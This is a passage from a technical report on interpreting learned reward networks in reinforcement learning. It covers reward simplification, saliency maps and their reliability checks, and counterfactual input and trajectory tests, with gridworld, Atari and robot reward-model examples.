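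ExpRD assumes that the original reward is right, so it can't interpret a reward network whose purpose is in doubt. A follow-up, *Informativeness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), repeatedly redesigns the reward to suit the learner's current policy, so the reward to be inspected keeps changing.

### Later searches for simple rewards

Few researchers have built directly on preprocessing. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives only Jenner and Gleave's method as an example of evaluating rewards by turning them into a readable equivalent. The closest recent work is *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025), in which Shehab, Tercan and Ozay start with a policy instead of a reward network, write down all the rewards that would produce it, and search for the simplest. Their rewards can change over time, and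 they measure simplicity either by the number of changes or by the number of basic patterns needed to build the reward at every time step.

Shehab and colleagues' gridworld has 25 cells, including a home and a source of water, and the agent's interest in each varies over 50 steps. The search for few patterns recovered clean heatmaps of the two locations, less noisy than those from an earlier method. However, many pairs of patterns fit equally well, and the researchers aligned theirs with the true ones before plotting, which requires knowing the true reward. The search for few changes found all five true changes when it had the exact policy or 8 million recorded runs, but only about one with 200,000 runs. A very simple result may therefore mean only that there was too little data to support a more complicated one.

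### Equivalent on paper

Preprocessing can also hide how hard a reward is to learn from. In the task with the key, the agent failed with the original reward but succeeded with a shaped version of it. If someone preprocessed the shaped reward and recovered the original, the plot would show the goal accurately but mislead readers about what the agent was likely to learn.

*Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) explains part of the effect with a 2003 result by Wiewiora. Given the same sequence of experience, an agent trained with shaping learns the same policy as an unshaped agent that starts with the potential as its estimate of how good each state is, and this starting estimate can help or hurt learning. Even adding a constant to the potential can change how much experience an agent needs, and *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement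 Learning* (2025) confirmed this for deep networks. Jenner and Gleave consider the problem most serious where training is difficult, which includes many of the tasks that need a learned reward.

The set of equivalent rewards is too large in this sense, but it can also be too small, because it requires rewards to be equivalent in every possible environment and most people care about only a few. Allowing S'-redistribution would enlarge the set and let the search turn the −2 and 8 on the slippery floor back into two zeros. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that this larger set still has exactly one member that minimizes a weighted sum of squares. However, the resulting plot is valid only for one set of dynamics.

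Knowing only part of an environment's dynamics doesn't seem to allow many more simplifications. Jenner and colleagues considered someone who knows that a gridworld has no teleportation but not where its walls are. They proved that potential shaping is still the only thing this person can safely add to a reward, provided the agent might be able to choose between the possible next states.

Neither Jenner and Gleave nor Devidze and colleagues tested their methods with readers. Devidze and colleagues use sparsity as a proxy for ease of interpretation. The researchers who judged a preprocessed heatmap easy to understand already knew the true reward and printed it beside the result. Someone inspecting a network with an unknown objective would have no plot of the true reward for comparison.

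## Saliency maps of reward networks and how far to trust them

A saliency map shows how strongly each part of a network's input affects its output, usually as colours laid over the input image. A plot of a reward network's output on each transition doesn't show this. Researchers developed saliency maps for image classifiers and then used them on game-playing agents. Michaud and colleagues adapted two kinds, gradient saliency and occlusion maps, to reward networks.

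### How to make a map

Gradient saliency is the derivative of the reward with respect to each input value. If x is the brightness of one pixel in s', its saliency is ∂R/∂x, or |∂R/∂x| if only the size matters. One backward pass through the network, the same calculation that training uses, gives the derivatives for every pixel. For the reward R = 3x₁ − 0.5x₂, the saliencies are 3 and −0.5 whatever the values of x₁ and x₂. In a deep network, the saliencies differ from one transition to the next.

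A derivative describes only the effect of a very small change. Suppose a reward network outputs 1 when one pixel is brighter than 0.5 and 0 otherwise. The derivative is zero almost everywhere, although that pixel alone determines the reward. In *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) found the same problem in a system whose workings they knew completely, an Atari console rebuilt as a program that allows gradient calculations. In Space Invaders, the joystick moves the player's cannon, but the plain gradient of the screen with respect to the joystick was zero because the console stores the cannon's position as a whole number. They got the correct map only after smoothing that step.

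An occlusion map uses larger changes. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, blurred one small region of the screen at a time:

1. Make a blurred copy A of the whole frame I, using a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 3.
2. Choose a location (i, j) and make a mask M that is highest there and falls towards zero with distance, following a Gaussian curve with a variance of 25.
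3. Combine the two images pixel by pixel as I' = I × (1 − M) + A × M, so that the frame is blurry around (i, j) and sharp elsewhere.
4. Run the network on I and on I', and record half the squared difference between the outputs.
5. Repeat this for every fifth pixel in each direction, then enlarge the grid of scores to the size of the frame.

An 80 by 80 frame needs 256 blurred versions. Greydanus and colleagues made one map for the agent's action scores and another for its value estimate, the return it expects from the current state. The equivalent score for a reward network is ½(R(I) − R(I'))². Squaring removes the sign, so the map can't show whether a region raises or lowers the reward. It also exaggerates differences between regions. A region that changes the reward by 0.1 gets a hundredth of the saliency of one that changes it by 1.

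Michaud and colleagues recommend gradients when the input values are largely independent of each other, as in a gridworld where each pixel is a separate cell. In an Atari frame, an object covers a block of pixels and changing any one of them may not affect the network's output, so an occlusion map with a suitable blur is easier to read. A robot's joint angles can't be blurred like neighbouring pixels, so gradients are the natural choice there too. But the size of a gradient depends on the input's units, so measuring a distance in centimetres instead of metres divides its gradient by 100.

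Blurring also misses some dependencies. It leaves a flat area unchanged, so the area has no saliency even if the network depends on its being empty. For example, a gridworld network in Michaud and colleagues' study gave a reward whenever no goal block was visible, but blurring empty floor would have had no effect on its output.

They also tried four other methods, which performed poorly in their setting. Integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. Guided Grad-CAM combines a coarse map from a late layer of the network with a modified gradient. DeepLift compares the network's activity with its activity on a reference input. Shapley values average each input's contribution over many combinations of the other inputs.

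### Three conclusions from one map

One of Michaud and colleagues' occlusion maps highlighted the ball in Breakout. Someone looking at it could draw three conclusions about the reward network:

- **Sensitivity:** the output changes when the pixels around the ball change.
- **Concept:** the network detects the ball and uses its position or direction.
- **Behaviour:** an agent trained on this reward would act differently if the network couldn't see the ball.

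An occlusion map directly measures the network's sensitivity to one kind of blur. Conclusions about concepts and behaviour need other evidence. Some popular saliency methods don't even establish sensitivity, because their maps hardly depend on what the network has learned.

### Checking that a map depends on the network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the learned weights of image classifiers with random ones, layer by layer, starting from the output. A map that explains what the network learned should change substantially as the weights are replaced. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed this test. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed, because their maps stayed almost the same even when every layer was random. A simple edge detector, which uses no network, produced very similar pictures.

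With integrated gradients, the signs of the values changed almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but the outline of a bird was still visible after several more blocks of layers were randomized. The method multiplies its averaged gradients by the difference between the image and a blank baseline, so a bright object on a black background tends to show up whatever the network computes. Many Atari screens have bright objects on a black background, which may be one reason the method worked poorly for Michaud and colleagues.

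In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained new networks to memorise them. The integrated-gradients maps changed but still showed the object's shape clearly enough that an analyst could mistake them for real explanations.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that test results depend on the images, so a failed test doesn't always mean that a method is useless. When a picture contains one object, trained and random networks may both respond mainly to that object. The study used pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label, and both plain gradients and guided backpropagation passed. Atari frames also contain several objects, so tests on single-object photographs may understate how well these methods work on them.

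Michaud and colleagues cited Adebayo and colleagues' tests in support of gradient maps, but those tests did not include reward networks or occlusion maps. In *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, Huber, Limmer and André (2021) tested five methods that alter the input, using agents trained on four games. Greydanus and colleagues' maps changed little when the output layer was randomized, although this layer has the most direct effect on the agent's decision. Replacing the blur with black circles made almost no difference. Scoring only the chosen action, instead of all the actions together, made the maps depend much more on the output layer. A reward network has only one output, so its maps should not have this particular problem.

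Huber and colleagues also checked whether the highlighted pixels mattered most. They started with a frame that was entirely black or entirely noise, restored 84 pixels at a time from most to least salient, and tracked the agent's estimate of its future return. With a good map, the estimate should recover quickly, which gives a large area under the curve. The table compares the blur method with a method that covers square patches in black and with restoring pixels in random order.

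| Game | Black frame: blur | Black frame: patches | Black frame: random | Noise frame: blur | Noise frame: patches | Noise frame: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man | 0.66 | 3.08 | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.85 |
| Breakout | 3.04 | 3.16 | 2.13 | −1.01 | −0.72 | −2.21 |
| Frostbite | 0.58 | 5.65 | 0.51 | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.88 |
| Space Invaders | 0.73 | 1.01 | 0.56 | −0.60 | −0.70 | −1.10 |

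The blur method did poorly in Pac-Man and Frostbite, where it was only slightly better than random order on black frames and slightly worse on noise frames. Black patches did very well on black frames but were also worse than random on noise frames in those two games. The figures are averages over 1,000 states per game, and many of the standard deviations are as large as the averages. Still, the pattern suggests that each method measures sensitivity to its own type of damage. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI, likewise warns that such tests are sensitive to the size of the altered regions and to what replaces them.

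### From highlighted pixels to concepts

Greydanus and colleagues tested their saliency maps on agents trained to copy an expert, with "hint pixels" added at the top of the screen. For some agents the hints encoded the expert's most likely action, and for a control group they were random. The two groups played indistinguishably, but the maps clearly highlighted the hints only for the agents that could use them. In a survey of 31 students, 35.5% correctly picked the control agent as the more robust one after watching ordinary video, and 58.1% did so after seeing the maps.

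The test shows that occlusion maps can expose an obvious shortcut, but the hints were in a fixed place and had only one possible use. Ordinary screens allow many more interpretations. In Pong, for instance, the maps showed the agent attending to its own paddle and hardly at all to the ball. Greydanus and colleagues concluded that it was exploiting a predictable opponent with a precise series of moves. That may be right, but Maier and colleagues point out that the hint pixels were the only case in which Greydanus's team verified a map.

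Explanations based on saliency maps often went untested. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) searched 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents that used saliency maps as evidence. Forty of the claims tried to explain the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence. Some could hardly be tested, such as a claim that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

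Atrey and colleagues then tested three explanations of this kind on agents they had trained. They used a version of Atari that let them change the game's state directly, so the edited screens were ones the game could draw. They made gradient, blur and object-masking maps of each edited screen.

In a well-known Breakout strategy, the agent digs a tunnel through the wall so that the ball bounces around behind it. The saliency maps highlighted the tunnel, which suggested that the agent had learned to recognise tunnels and aim at them. Atrey and colleagues tested this by moving the wall and its tunnel sideways. If the network had a general concept of a tunnel, the saliency should have moved with it. Instead, the saliency weakened when the wall moved left and strengthened when it moved right. The pattern also failed to hold when they mirrored the whole scene, including the ball and paddle.

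In Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man, the displayed score was often as salient as the player. Atrey and colleagues tested four changes to the display, which were resetting it to zero every few steps, replacing it with random numbers, fixing it at one value, and making it count down from 3,000. All four affected the agent's total reward, usually because the agent died early. The agent was sensitive to the display, as the maps suggested. But the display's saliency stayed close to its original pattern under every change, and its small variations correlated only weakly with the loss in performance (coefficients of 0.04 to 0.27). A reader could not have used the map's intensity to predict which change would reduce performance most.

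The remaining test checked whether enemies in Amidar became more salient as they approached the player, as they had seemed to in the saliency maps. Measurements over 1,000 frames showed no consistent relationship between distance and salience, and moving the enemies closer or further away had almost no effect.

The tunnel result is weaker evidence about the agent than it may appear, because Atrey and colleagues measured how the map changed but not whether the paddle still sent the ball towards the moved tunnel. The agent might recognise tunnels only in some places, or it might recognise them everywhere without the map showing it. In both cases, one map did not justify a claim about tunnels in general.

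In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) got better predictions by adding up saliency over whole objects and comparing many agents on the same images. In Breakout, DQN and QR-DQN agents gave about 60% of their saliency to the bricks, while A2C and PPO agents gave about 20%. Recolouring the bricks almost destroyed the DQN and QR-DQN agents' performance but hardly affected the others. Altering the score display and part of the wall, which had little saliency, had no measurable effect on any of the agents. The differences between algorithms also appeared with three other saliency methods.

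This is good evidence that saliency can predict which agents will fail. It doesn't show that the networks have a concept of a brick, since they may depend only on its shade of grey. Beylier and colleagues addressed this problem in a version of Pong with two balls. Agents preferred to play the ball with more saliency, and they kept this preference when the balls swapped colours.

Agreement with human attention is a weaker test. In *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents*, Nikulin, Ianina and colleagues (2019) built an attention layer into agents for six games and compared its maps with recordings of where human players looked. A close match makes a map seem sensible, but a network can use the same part of the screen as a person and take different information from it.

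Similar claims still appear in robotics. *WorldGuide* (2026) presents attention maps that concentrate on grippers and target objects, and concludes that its model is strongly immune to visual distractions. Establishing this would require adding distractions and measuring success. *VLA-Trace* (2026) comes closer to such a test by covering target objects, grippers, robot bodies or the background in the camera image and measuring how often the robot policy still succeeds. It interprets each drop in success according to which kind of region was covered and how, because removing an object's appearance and boundary is a harsher change than a mild edit.

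### What carries over to reward networks

Most of these experiments were on agents, but the same cautions about concepts apply to reward networks, because both kinds of network often process the same images with similar layers, and blurred frames are unusual inputs for both. The Amidar result suggests that two reward networks could have equally bright maps but make very different errors.

A reward network affects behaviour less directly than an agent's network does. An agent's output selects its next action, so an experimenter can edit the screen and see what the agent does. A reward network affects behaviour only when someone trains a policy on it, and training depends on how rewards compare across many transitions. Michaud and colleagues point out that a large change in the outputs, such as positive rescaling, may leave the best policy unchanged, while a small one, such as swapping the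 rewards of the best and second-best states, may alter it substantially. Their Seaquest reward became much noisier after they removed its most salient feature, yet a policy trained on it still performed better than random.

An unsigned saliency map is the same for a reward R and its negation, −R, because the two have the same gradient magnitudes and squared occlusion scores. A reward that trains an agent to reach a goal could therefore have the same map as one that trains it to avoid that goal.

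Saliency maps of a trained agent can't replace maps of its reward. *Leveraging Reward Consistency for Interpretable Feature Discovery in Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of two agents that both move right, one to catch a ball and the other to avoid a different ball. A method that looks for features that preserve the action would explain both in the same way. Yang, Wang and colleagues instead searched for the parts of the screen that an agent needs to keep earning the same reward. An agent can also attend to things that don't affect its reward, as some of Beylier and colleagues' agents did when they continued to attend to a second Pong ball that never earned them anything.

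### How shaping changes a saliency map

Potential shaping causes a problem that is specific to rewards. Adding γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to a reward R gives a shaped reward R' with these gradients:

∂R'/∂s' = ∂R/∂s' + γ∇Φ(s')

∂R'/∂s = ∂R/∂s − ∇Φ(s)

where ∇Φ is the gradient of the potential. Two equivalent rewards can therefore have completely different maps, and both maps can be accurate.

A state with a single pixel is enough to show this. Let its brightness be x before a step and x' after it, let the task never end, and let γ be 0.9. The reward is x', so the agent should keep the pixel bright. The gradient is 1 for the next state and 0 for the current state. Now choose the potential Φ(x) = −x/0.9. The shaped reward is

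x' + 0.9 × (−x'/0.9) + x/0.9 = x/0.9

The gradient is now 0 for the next state and 1.11 for the current state. All the saliency has moved to the current state's image, so a reader might think that the network ignores the result of the action. Michaud and colleagues drew a correct conclusion from a similar contrast between s and s' in their gridworld, but they knew it was correct only because they tested it with edited inputs.

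Shaping can also make a saliency map highlight something irrelevant. A second pixel in the example could show the brightness y of a background lamp, which has no effect on the original reward. The potential Φ = 10y would then give this pixel a gradient of 9 in the next state and −10 in the current one. The lamp would dominate the map, although the best policy would be the same. Occlusion maps have the same fault, since altering the lamp in either image changes the shaped reward.

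A network that receives only s' is safe from shaping if s' is a single image, because shaping needs both states. Michaud and colleagues' Atari networks received the four latest frames, so s' also contained most of the frames in s. A potential that depends only on the newest frame of each state can therefore shape the learned reward without being noticed.

Positive rescaling is less of a problem because it multiplies every gradient by the same factor, so the saliency map looks the same once the colours are rescaled to match.

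The algebra suggests a partial remedy. In two consecutive transitions, s₀ to s₁ and s₁ to s₂, the shared state s₁ appears first as the next state and then as the current state. Shaping adds γ∇Φ(s₁) to its gradient in the first transition and subtracts ∇Φ(s₁) in the second. Discounting the second gradient and adding the two removes the shaping:

∂R(s₀, a₀, s₁)/∂s₁ + γ ∂R(s₁, a₁, s₂)/∂s₁

For the bright pixel, this gives 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1 with the original reward and 0 + 0.9 × 1.11 = 1 with the shaped one. For the lamp, it gives 9 + 0.9 × (−10) = 0. The same idea works for occlusion if s₁ is blurred in both transitions and the change in their discounted sum is recorded. The gradient version needs the signs of the gradients, but Michaud and colleagues plotted only magnitudes. The method also does not address S'-redistribution, and it still measures sensitivity rather than behaviour.

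Another option is to simplify the reward with Jenner and Gleave's method and then compute a saliency map of the result, but the map then depends on the choice of cost function. Choices made in training can have a similar effect. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) penalises large rewards and rapid changes over time, because many rewards fit the same comparisons. Part of any saliency map of such a network will reflect that penalty rather than the human preferences.

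Sometimes researchers want to see the potential itself. In *VRAIL*, Kim, Jang and Han (2025) trained an agent on Taxi-v3, a small game in which a taxi collects and delivers a passenger. They learned a simple potential from the features of the state and read its weights as measures of importance. By this measure, having the passenger on board was an important subgoal. The weights help explain how the agent makes progress, but the game gives no extra reward for picking the passenger up, so a reader who took them as a description of the reward would get the objective wrong.

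### Using maps to suggest hypotheses

Michaud and colleagues accept most of these limits. They recommend using saliency maps to suggest hypotheses and edited inputs to test them, because a map gives a quick overview while good edits take time to make. Atrey and colleagues also call maps exploratory. This defence is reasonable, since a hypothesis can be useful whatever its source. In the gridworld, the map led Michaud and colleagues to a rule they probably would not have guessed from the environment's code.

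For this to work, the hypothesis has to be specific enough for a test to disprove. Atrey and colleagues propose a standard form: a concept is salient, so the agent has learned a certain representation, which results in a certain behaviour. For a reward network, the equivalent would name the feature, the rule and the predicted output after an edit. An example is "The network outputs 1 when the ball is touching a block and moving upwards, so moving the ball away from the blocks will reduce the output to 0". "The network attends to the ball" is too vague because it doesn't predict how an edit would change the output.

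The test must also use a different kind of evidence from the map, because blurring the ball again would only confirm that the first measurement was repeatable. If the hypothesis is about behaviour, changing the network's output isn't enough, since that change might not affect what the agent learns.

Regions with low saliency also need testing, because the reward may depend on them even when the map doesn't show it. Gradients can miss thresholds, blurring can miss the effect of empty areas, and shaping can cancel a real dependence in one of the two states. An investigator who tests only the bright regions will not find these errors. Michaud and colleagues warn that their methods are not guaranteed to reveal problems and could give engineers a false sense of security.

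Recent studies of robot reward models often test the model's scores directly. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) surveys 114 methods and introduces a test set of 1,117 real robot videos. Some of the comparisons test whether a model can distinguish a movement from its intended effect, or a completed step from one that later comes undone. Across 27 models, the moment-by-moment scores followed the progression of the video more closely than the state of the task. This would be hard to detect with a saliency map, because the map may still highlight the gripper and the object when the model is tracking the passage of time.

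In *RoboReward*, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave 5 out of 5 to a robot that failed to pull out a drawer and only 2 out of 5 to one that succeeded. To check whether the model was hallucinating events, the researchers asked it to describe the videos in great detail. A description can expose a misperception that a saliency map would miss, but it is a separate output from the score and may not reflect what determined it.

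In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) edited whole objects instead. They studied the robot reward model Robometer on a task that required opening the middle drawer of a cabinet. Robometer scored a success higher than a failure 85% of the time, but only 54% of the time when the failure was opening the wrong drawer. A saliency map highlighting the gripper and the moving drawer could look sensible for both a success and a wrong-drawer failure, because the difference is whether the instruction named that drawer.

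Luo and colleagues re-rendered each video with every object not named in the instruction back in its starting position, then scored it again. Training a policy on the original scores raised its success rate by 10.2 percentage points and its rate of wrong-drawer failures by 10.9 points. Training on the scores from the re-rendered videos raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9. The edit therefore tested both the suspected cause and its effect on behaviour, but it required a simulator that could redraw the scene.

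## Testing a reward network with counterfactual inputs and trajectories

A counterfactual test changes part of a reward network's input, keeps the rest fixed, and compares the new output with what a hypothesis predicts. The tester can edit a single transition by hand, for example by deleting an object from the image of the next state s', but the environment might never produce the edited image. Alternatively, a program can return to one state of a recorded run, take different actions from there, and compare the rewards of the two continuations. The alternative trajectory always obeys the environment's rules, but it can differ from the original only in ways that the agent can cause.

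### The shortcut in CoinFlipGoal

Michaud and colleagues used hand-edited inputs to confirm the gridworld shortcut described earlier, in which a network had learned to output 1 whenever no goal block was visible. In this gridworld, CoinFlipGoal, the agent observes an 11 by 11 greyscale image, and the environment places the goal at random in the top left or bottom right corner at the start of each episode. They trained the network by regression on an expert's transitions, giving it the images before and after each step, s and s'.

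The environment's code outputs 1 if the agent in s' covers a goal block that was visible in s, and 0 otherwise. A network following this rule would need both images, since the agent's block hides the goal when covering it. But a gradient saliency map showed that the network's output was sensitive mainly to s'. The researchers therefore guessed that the network follows a simpler rule, outputting 0 if a goal block is visible anywhere in s' and 1 if not. This rule works in CoinFlipGoal because there is only one goal, and it disappears only when the agent covers it.

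The two rules agree on every step up to and including the one that reaches the goal, so no number of these ordinary transitions could show which rule the network used. They disagree when there is no goal or more than one, and Michaud and colleagues made three such transitions by hand:

| Edited transition | True rule | Conjectured rule | Network's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| No goal anywhere | 0 | 1 | Close to 1 |
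| Two goals, agent reaches one | 1 | 0 | Close to 0 |
| Many goals, agent reaches one | 1 | 0 | Large negative number |

All three outputs contradict the true rule. The results for no goal and two goals fit the conjecture, but the result for many goals doesn't, because the conjectured rule never gives less than 0. The network doesn't subtract 1 for each visible goal either, since that would give −1 for two goals, and the network's outputs in that case were only slightly negative. The conjecture is therefore right about the feature but not about the exact function.

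### Wrong outputs, good policy

The slightly negative outputs come from TwoGoals, the gridworld with a goal in both corners, where an agent can encounter one of the edited inputs. The policy trained on these outputs did well because reaching a goal still gave the highest output available. If the network output exactly −0.1 away from the goals and 0 on them, adding 0.1 to every step would give 0 and 0.1, which is the true reward divided by ten. When every episode has the same length, neither adding a constant nor dividing by ten changes which policy is best.

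The learned rule would fail if the environment contained the goal-removing object that Michaud and colleagues imagined. Once the agent reached the object, the network would output about 1 at every step, while the true reward would stay at 0. In TwoGoals, covering one goal leaves the other visible and earns a learned reward of only about 0, so the object would be a much better target. Michaud and colleagues didn't build this environment, but the prediction follows directly from their no-goal test.

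### Generating alternative trajectories

*Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2024) automates the process, because good edits take time to make by hand. Each explanation is a pair of short trajectories that start in the same state, with the average reward per step that the network gives to each. In the paper's example, a car that drives straight gets a reward of 4 and one that swerves gets 2. A reader might conclude that the reward function penalises swerving or getting close to the other lane, and would need more pairs to tell which.

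They preferred trajectories to single edited states because an edited state can be impossible to reach and can't show behaviour that takes several steps. To choose between possible pairs, they adapted six criteria from earlier research on counterfactual explanations:

| Criterion | What the search prefers |
|---|---|
| Validity | A large difference between the two average rewards |
| Proximity | Trajectories with similar positions, actions and surroundings |
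| Diversity | Lengths, starting times and directions of change unlike those of earlier pairs |
| State importance | A starting state where the policy strongly favours some actions |
| Realisticness | An alternative with a higher reward than the original |
| Sparsity | Short trajectories |

The program rescales each score to lie between 0 and 1 and adds them up using adjustable weights. The total is the pair's quality.

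Two of the definitions have odd consequences. Realisticness is based on the assumption that a policy trained on the reward would probably produce high-reward trajectories, so it is higher for alternatives that score better than the agent's actual behaviour. When an alternative scores worse, Realisticness falls as Validity rises, so the search tends to miss examples of behaviour that the network penalises. The printed formula for state importance, −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s), is the policy's entropy, which is highest when all actions are equally likely. This is the opposite of the stated aim, but it may be only a sign error in the text.

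Wehner and colleagues compared two ways of finding good pairs. Their Monte Carlo method adapts the tree search that Go programs use to look ahead:

1. Start from a state in the original run. The possible moves are the agent's usual actions plus an extra one that ends the trajectory.
2. Pick a branch that has led to high-quality pairs or that the search has rarely tried, and extend it by one action.
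3. Play random actions from there until the trajectory ends, and calculate the quality of the resulting pair.
4. Use that quality to update the estimates for the actions that led there. After ten such trials, commit to the best action and continue from the next state.
5. Repeat for every state in the original run and keep the best pair.

The deviate-and-continue method is simpler. It samples actions from the agent's policy until one leads somewhere the original run didn't go. After three such deviations, it samples from the policy without requiring deviations, with a 55% chance of stopping at each step. It also tries every starting state and keeps the best pair.

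### A neural network in place of a person

Wehner and colleagues tested both methods on one reward function, which AIRL had learned from 1,000 expert runs in a gridworld rescue task. The agent has 75 steps in a burning building with seven people and a fire extinguisher. The true reward is 10 for each person rescued and 1 for each step spent using the extinguisher.

To measure how much the explanations convey, they trained a second neural network to predict the learned reward from 800 pairs, as a stand-in for a human reader. This network received 46 features that the researchers had written by hand, such as the number of people saved and the distance to the extinguisher. It learned to predict the average reward of each trajectory and the difference within each pair. The test was how well its predictions correlated with the learned reward on 600 unseen pairs. Wehner (2023), in *Counterfactual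 Explanations of Learned Reward Functions*, gives the exact correlations:

| | Monte Carlo search | Deviate and continue | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average quality | 1.44 | 1.32 | 1.1 |
| Seconds per explanation | 14.86 | 5.46 | 0.04 |
| Average length in steps | 2.76 | 4.96 | 7.41 |
| Correlation, each trajectory's reward | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Correlation, difference within a pair | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.15 |

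The Monte Carlo search was best on both quality and prediction, and choosing pairs carefully works clearly better than generating them at random. But a correlation of 0.60 means the predictions account for only about 36% of the variation in the learned reward. The test was also fairly easy for each method, because a third of the 600 test pairs came from the same method as the training pairs.

Of the six criteria, Validity had the strongest link to good predictions. Sparsity had almost no link, or a slightly negative one, but Wehner and colleagues warn against applying this result to people, who can compare only a few features at once. The proximity criterion may not reflect people's preferences well. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) reports a pilot study in which 20 online workers chose between counterfactual explanations for an ordinary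 prediction model. Their preferences matched that criterion in only 63.81% of cases.

### Faults that no trajectory can reveal

A reader can use counterfactual trajectories to predict a network's rewards correctly and still miss its faults. In CoinFlipGoal, the agent can't remove the goal or add another one, so every alternative route to the goal fits the true rule. A reader of these explanations would conclude that the network rewards reaching the goal. Their predictions would be correct for every route, with a correlation of 1, but they would miss the shortcut that Michaud and colleagues found with a single edited image.

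Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, found the same limit when they used alterations to train a reward rather than test it. They wanted a robot arm to avoid passing over a laptop with a harmless cup beside it. Moving the arm away from the laptop also moved it away from the cup, and none of their models learned from such corrections that only the laptop mattered. When they instead kept the arm's motion fixed and moved the laptop, one of their models, which received each object's type and position relative to the arm, learned a feature close to the true one. The graph networks they tried penalized too wide an area, and an earlier method couldn't link the feature to the laptop at all.

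### Shaping in a pair of trajectories

Potential shaping can also change what an alternative trajectory seems to show. In the corridor A, B, C, G from earlier in the report, compare a step from B to C with a step from B to A. Both steps earn 0 under the original reward, but they earn 1.1 and −0.7 under the distance-shaped reward. The two rewards produce the same best policy, yet a search that favours large reward differences would select this pair only under the shaped reward.

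Shaping cancels out if both trajectories have the same length, end in the same state, and have their rewards discounted and added instead of averaged. Under the distance-shaped reward, going from B to C and back earns 1.1 + 0.9 × (−0.8) = 0.38, and going from B to A and back earns −0.7 + 0.9 × 1.2 = 0.38. The difference is 0, as it is under the original reward. The plain averages that Wehner and colleagues use would be 0.15 and 0.25, which suggests a preference for turning back towards A. Their method gives both trajectories the same length but doesn't require them to end in the same state.

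### Inputs that could never occur

Hand edits can produce impossible inputs, and the network's output on these may not matter, since it affects no policy. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* warns about inputs outside the training distribution, so an odd output might also show only that the input was unfamiliar.

The objection has some force against the many-goals test, where a large negative output could be a meaningless reaction to a crowded image. It is weaker against the no-goal and two-goal tests, because Michaud and colleagues used a definite rule to predict those outputs before running the tests. But an impossible input can only show what rule the network follows. Whether that rule does harm depends on the environments where the network is used, as TwoGoals and the imaginary goal-removing object show.

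Some edits avoid the problem because they leave the input normal. Luo and colleagues kept the recordings of a robot opening drawers and changed only the written instruction, so that it named the upper drawer instead of the middle one. The reward model Robometer still gave higher scores to the runs that opened the middle drawer. Its score evidently depended on the type of task but not on which drawer the instruction named.

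Their other edit, which redraws the scene with the unnamed objects back in their starting positions, can produce a physically inconsistent video, such as one where the gripper pulls on a drawer that stays shut. To check whether redrawing alone caused the improvement, they redrew the scenes without moving anything. Policies trained on those scores still learned to open the wrong drawer more often, so the benefit came from putting the objects back.

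Luo and colleagues also found a way to predict behaviour from altered scores, which Michaud and colleagues couldn't do. They ran the policy before training it on the reward, sorted the runs by outcome, and compared the average score of the bad outcome with that of the outcomes it could replace. If the bad outcome scores higher, training should make it more common. In a stacking task, runs that stacked the wrong cube averaged 0.67 and correct runs averaged 0.55. Training on these scores raised the rate of wrong-cube stacks from 20% to 69%. On the redrawn scenes, wrong-cube runs averaged 0.01 and correct runs 0.55, and training eliminated wrong-cube stacks.

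The check gave the right prediction in all nine studies, and seven of those predictions came before training. It works because it includes what the policy already does and how those outcomes score, which a single altered input doesn't show. It can't predict a failure that the untrained policy never produces, so it would miss the goal-removing object unless the policy sometimes ran into it.

### A reward too noisy to summarise

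The reward function that Wehner and colleagues studied often gave different values to situations that looked alike. A search that favours large differences could therefore select a chance difference as the clearest example of what the network rewards. If the differences were pure noise with a normal distribution, the largest of 70 would exceed two standard deviations about 96% of the time. One safeguard would be to measure how much the reward varies between nearly identical trajectories and ignore any difference that isn't much larger.

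Wehner suggests that noise, too little training data, details lost in the 46 features, and poor coverage of the environment may have kept the correlations from rising above 0.60. His results point mainly to coverage. When he tested the stand-in network on new pairs from the same method that had produced its training pairs, the correlation was at least 0.95 for all three methods, including random actions, but predictions were much worse on trajectories from the other methods. The features and 800 examples were therefore enough to predict the reward on familiar kinds of trajectory, although averaging over several steps may have hidden some of the noise.

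Some of the apparent noise may also have a cause that isn't visible in the pairs. *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble* (2022) argues that rewards from adversarial training depend on the environment's dynamics and on the policy trained alongside them. Two situations that look the same to a person might therefore get different rewards because the policy treated them differently during training, and a summary in terms of people and fire extinguishers would not capture that difference.

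### Alterations that nobody thinks of

A hand-made test covers only what the tester thinks to change. Luo and colleagues' check has the same weakness, because someone has to define "opened the wrong drawer" as an outcome before comparing its score with the others. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes several ways to produce alternative action sequences, but some start with a question from the user, so they depend on the user asking about the right thing.

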